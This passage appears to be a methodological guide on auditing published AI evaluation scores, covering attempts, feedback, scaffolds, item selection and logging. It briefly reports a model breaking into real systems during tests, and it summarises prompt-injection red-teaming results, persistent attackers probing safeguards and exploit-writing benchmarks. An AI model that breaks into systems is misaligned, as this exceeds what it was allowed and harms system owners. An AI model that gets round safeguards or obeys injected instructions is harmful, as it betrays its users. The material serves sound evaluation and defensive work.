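The method also separates search from measurement by choosing α with a preliminary scan that needs no judging, then estimating the rate from new samples. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, and about 1,000 judged samples were enough for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000. The formula can be inaccurate if *s* changes between the two settings. Importance weighting was more accurate when a failure could take only one form, but its estimates were sometimes far off when failures took several forms.

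The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs only one model. It pauses partway through the answers, looks for signs inside the model that some of them are heading towards the failure, and devotes more of the remaining samples to those. Evaluators should first test any method on failures common enough to count directly, checking whether it overestimates or underestimates them and by how much. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or misdirects auditors.

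## Checking whether feedback shaped a published score

Readers usually can't rerun the test behind a published score, so they have to judge from its description whether feedback, extra attempts or selection contributed to the score. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded "39 of 40 times" at cutting the load times of a web app's pages. That could mean one attempt at each of 40 pages, or 40 attempts at the whole job. It could also mean that a page counted as a success if any of three attempts worked. Under that rule, a model with a 71% chance on each independent attempt would score about the same, because 1 − 0.29<sup>3</sup> is about 97.6%. The post's wording doesn't rule this out, though nothing suggests that Anthropic counted this way.

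### Seven questions

| Question | What a missing answer permits | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many attempts did the model or attacker get at each item? | An item may count as solved if any of several attempts succeeded | Too high as an estimate of success on one attempt |
| 2. What did the model see after each attempt? | The evaluator may have told it that it was wrong, or how to improve | Ability looks too high; on a safety test, the model looks too safe |
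| 3. Who decided when to stop? | Someone with the answer key may have stopped at the first success or prolonged only the failures | Too high |
| 4. Which submission counted? | The evaluator may have picked the best one afterwards | Too high if the best counted; in either direction if the last did |
| 5. Did memory carry over between items? | Hints on one item may have helped with later ones | Usually too high, and more so in a long test |
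| 6. Who tuned the scaffold, and on which items? | The evaluator may have tuned it on the test items, or not at all | Too high in the first case, too low in the second |
| 7. Did anyone choose items, attacks or settings after seeing results? | Failures may have disappeared from the test, or successful attacks may fill it | Towards whatever the person choosing was looking for |

The biases are relative to the model's unaided performance on a typical item. If the model made one uninterrupted attempt at each item, questions 2 to 4 have simple answers and the reader can move on to memory. If a question can't be answered, the score may still be right, but it is compatible with a wider range of unaided performance.

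### Attempts and attack budgets

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, answers many of these questions. Unless otherwise noted, its capability scores are averages over five trials per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic ran 10 or 15 trials per task, depending on the model, and gave a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 was 52.3%, close to the 51.8% on the public leaderboard, which comes from five trials.

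The description of OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, is less clear. It reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved the top score on 17 "targets", while two earlier models did so in 13 and 4 "trials", but it doesn't give the number of trials per target. The counts are comparable if every target had one trial. If targets had several, 17 targets could represent many more than 17 successful trials. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) also omits the number of runs from its ranking of models on a test of long conversations. It lists GPT-5.1 Thinking at 63.41 and GPT-5 Thinking at 63.19, a difference too small to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between runs.

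Evaluators also need a rule for scoring crashed runs. According to Anthropic, the leaderboard for Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and business tasks, counts a run as a failure if the software produced no record of it. Records were missing for 8 of 324 runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 of 324 for Claude Opus 4.8. Both models scored about three points lower on the leaderboard than in Anthropic's own results, and Anthropic attributes the difference to these runs.

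Anthropic reports attack budgets more fully than is usual. The following results are for Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. They were obtained without the additional defences designed specifically against such attacks.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
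| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Readers can see both how often an attack works and in how many scenarios one eventually succeeds. The two coding rows also show that an attack budget includes more than the number of attempts. Both attackers had 200 tries, but the security company Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate per attempt was six times as high.

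The attackers' training also explains the likely direction of the bias. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, so the rates are probably higher than an attacker who has never seen the target would achieve. For the browsing test, testers developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models, so that rate may be lower than an attacker who adapts to Fable 5.1 would achieve.

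The coding rates mostly describe Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead of Fable 5.1 when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request as related to hacking. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded on any of them. That puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its attack success rate at about 0.8%, but the limit doesn't apply to the full set of attacks because the safeguards had filtered out the requests that looked most suspicious. The 9.26% is a fair figure for customers, who get the same combination of models, but it doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks. Readers can notice this only because Anthropic published the breakdown.

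Summaries tend to omit these details. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but gives no attack budgets.

### Messages, stopping and the submission that counted

For another safety test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes both the attacker's budget and its feedback. An attacker model can make 400 calls to the protected model, gets feedback when the safeguards block it, and can rewind to an earlier point to try another approach. An automatic check then determines whether it achieved its goal. Readers can therefore tell that the result applies to a persistent attacker with feedback.

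When a report includes both a final score and the gain from feedback, readers can subtract to find the first-attempt score. McFadyen and colleagues report that models eventually solved 49.5% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam with correctness feedback, a gain of 25.2 points over their first submissions, so the first-submission score was about 24%. Readers can't do this for the paper's two hacking benchmarks, because the published results include neither the gain over first submissions nor any runs without feedback. An auditor would need the individual submissions to estimate unaided performance on those benchmarks.

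McFadyen and colleagues also describe what stayed in the model's context during a run. When the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with the model's own summary of them. That summary can retain the lesson of a failed attempt, so a log that records only "context shortened" does not show that the next attempt was independent.

A small formatting rule can determine which submission counts. BenchCAD tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional parts. Its original software grades the first block of code in each answer, but Anthropic graded the last. Grading the last block helps a model that corrects itself within an answer and hurts one that adds a worse version at the end. Anthropic disclosed the change, but it used OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison may involve two different rules.

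### Scaffolds, settings and selection

The scaffold can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic supplied the documents as text and measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5. Databricks, which created the benchmark, supplied them as images and measured 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's lead over Claude models on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench shrank or reversed when all the models used the same scaffold. It also notes that OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra came from a team of agents, which makes it a poor comparison for a single agent's score.

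On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that penalises edits outside the task, Fable 5.1 lost marks at high effort because it made small changes nobody had requested. Telling it to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic published the scores without that instruction, so it didn't tune the prompt to the test. The results did influence the scores more subtly, through the choice of effort level. The main comparison uses Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, which was its highest, and Fable 5's at a higher setting. Picking the highest score after seeing the results makes it slightly too high, though Anthropic also plots the results at the other levels, so readers can make their own comparison.

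Evaluators also risk tuning too little, especially outside evaluators with limited access. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to assess the model's ability to speed up AI research. With more time, METR might have found a better scaffold. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

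The timing of a decision to exclude items matters more than the number excluded. Anthropic removed 16 of 1,251 tasks from a legal benchmark because of faulty data, and states that it identified them before testing. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program, it removed 34 of 200 tasks because the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. That rule doesn't depend on how the evaluated model performed, so it can't be used to discard the model's failures one by one.

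Corrections to the questions need the same scrutiny. Experts corrected 31 of 71 problems in a physics benchmark that Anthropic used, after somebody had flagged them as ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. It is unclear how those problems were found. If people look for faults only in problems that a model failed, fixing those problems can raise its score, while faulty problems that it passed by luck stay uncorrected. Gupta and Siegel avoided this by reviewing every task in their benchmark before revising 54 of them.

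### An audit of ExploitBench

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in attacking V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities and 16 markers of progress, called flags, that range from reaching the faulty code to a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs (54%). That rate could be lower if the model received no feedback during the test.

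Anthropic ran each vulnerability five times under each of two conditions, for a total of 205 runs per condition. In the plain condition, the model made one uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. In the other, called AutoNudge, the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early without a full exploit. The nudge contained no hint about the vulnerability, but it came only after a failure, so it also revealed that the attempt had failed. This probably gave the model less new information than a verdict on an exam answer would, because a model can often see for itself whether an exploit runs.

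Most of the other answers are reassuring. An automatic checker graded every run, and it varied the layout of the computer's memory so that a memorised address would not work. Anthropic used the benchmark's fixed scaffold instead of its own. It calculated one of its measures from three of the five trials, chosen at random, which avoids the bias of choosing the best three. It is unclear from the description whether the agent's files were reset between runs. If they were not, a later run could have started with a partly finished exploit.

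The main problem is that the 222 full exploits come from both the plain and the nudged runs. Let *p* be the number from the plain runs. The nudged runs produced the other 222 − *p*, and there were only 205 nudged runs, so *p* must be at least 17. If nudging did not reduce the number of exploits, *p* is at most half of 222, or 111. The unaided success rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 54%.

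The flag counts can narrow this range. Anthropic reports an average of 11.80 flags in plain runs and 12.61 in nudged ones, so the nudged runs captured about 2,585 flags in total. If a full exploit always captures all 16 flags, which is not stated in the description, at most 161 nudged runs can have succeeded. At least 61 plain runs must then have succeeded, and the range becomes 30% to 54%. The small difference in average flags suggests a rate towards the upper end, but doesn't prove it.

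The count of full exploits in the plain condition would be enough to settle the question. A log showing when each nudge occurred would be even better. A run in the second condition is the same as a plain run until its first nudge, so an auditor could score all 410 runs on what the model did before any nudge and get an estimate of unaided performance from twice as many attempts.

Three percentages from Toolathlon's results are enough to work out how many tasks Fable 5.1 solved once, twice or three times. The model had three trials at each of 108 tasks. It succeeded in 77.8% of trials (252), solved 81.5% of tasks at least once (88), and solved 73.1% all three times (79). Those 79 tasks account for 237 successes. That leaves 15 for the nine tasks it solved at least once but not every time, so it must have solved six of them twice and three once. Its score on the first trial alone must lie between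 73.1% and 81.5%.

The comparison with Opus 5 is less reliable. Opus 5 scored 80.6%, succeeding in nine more trials than Fable 5.1. But Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and Opus 5 with them off. The safeguards passed 11 of Fable 5.1's trials partly or wholly to another model and ended four more, which counted as failures. These 15 trials could account for the whole gap, but readers would need a log of which model answered in each trial to tell whether they did.

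### What to record

An evaluator can make this kind of audit routine by keeping one row for every submission. In this invented log, a model has up to two submissions in each of three runs at the same item:

| Run | Submission | Score | Message returned | Context at the start | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fail | "Keep trying" | Fresh | Version 4 |
| 1 | 2 | Pass | None, run ended | Continued | Version 4 |
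| 2 | 1 | Pass | None, run ended | Fresh | Version 4 |
| 3 | 1 | Fail | "Keep trying" | Fresh | Version 5 |
| 3 | 2 | Fail | None, run ended | Continued | Version 5 |

The model passed on its first submission in one of three runs, and within two submissions in two of the three. The scaffold changed before the third run, so an auditor would also ask what prompted the change and whether the evaluator had planned it.

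The minimum record has five parts:

- Every submission, with its score, the exact message returned, and the model that produced it. This includes submissions from runs that crashed or that the evaluator later excluded.
- Every context reset, with a list of any notes, files or summaries that survived it.
- The order of the items and the rule that selected them.
- Every version of the scaffold and its settings, with the reason for each change and the items that the evaluator had studied before making it.
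- A dated plan, written before the first scored run, that fixes the items, number of attempts, feedback, stopping rule, exclusions and the submission that will count.

The log should record the settings the software actually used, since people can be mistaken about them. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had let Claude models reason before answering, because the default had changed. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrects the budget for one evaluation from a million tokens to "an unlimited token budget". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrects the effort level at which Fable 5 performed best on a simulated business from "max" to "high". Anthropic published all these corrections, but a reader who saw only the first versions would have answered an audit question incorrectly.

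Full transcripts are worth keeping even when the scores seem sufficient. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had language models compare transcripts of tasks that every tested model had solved. Predictions of performance on harder tasks based on these comparisons had less than a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only scores. Removing the tested models' reasoning from the transcripts made the predictions worse in programming, hacking and science, and developers of closed models often don't release that reasoning.

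Transcripts also need a complete index. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across that set while assembling material for METR, found a fourth case in it, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Evidently, at least a large developer can store transcripts on this scale. If transcripts contain dangerous information, the evaluator can publish the table of submissions and show the full text only to an outside auditor.

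Even a perfect log can't show what the evaluator intended before seeing the results, so the plan needs a date that others can verify. The evaluator can give the plan to an outside party or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the plan hasn't changed. The evaluator may still depart from the plan, for example to repair a broken task, but should report the score with and without the change.
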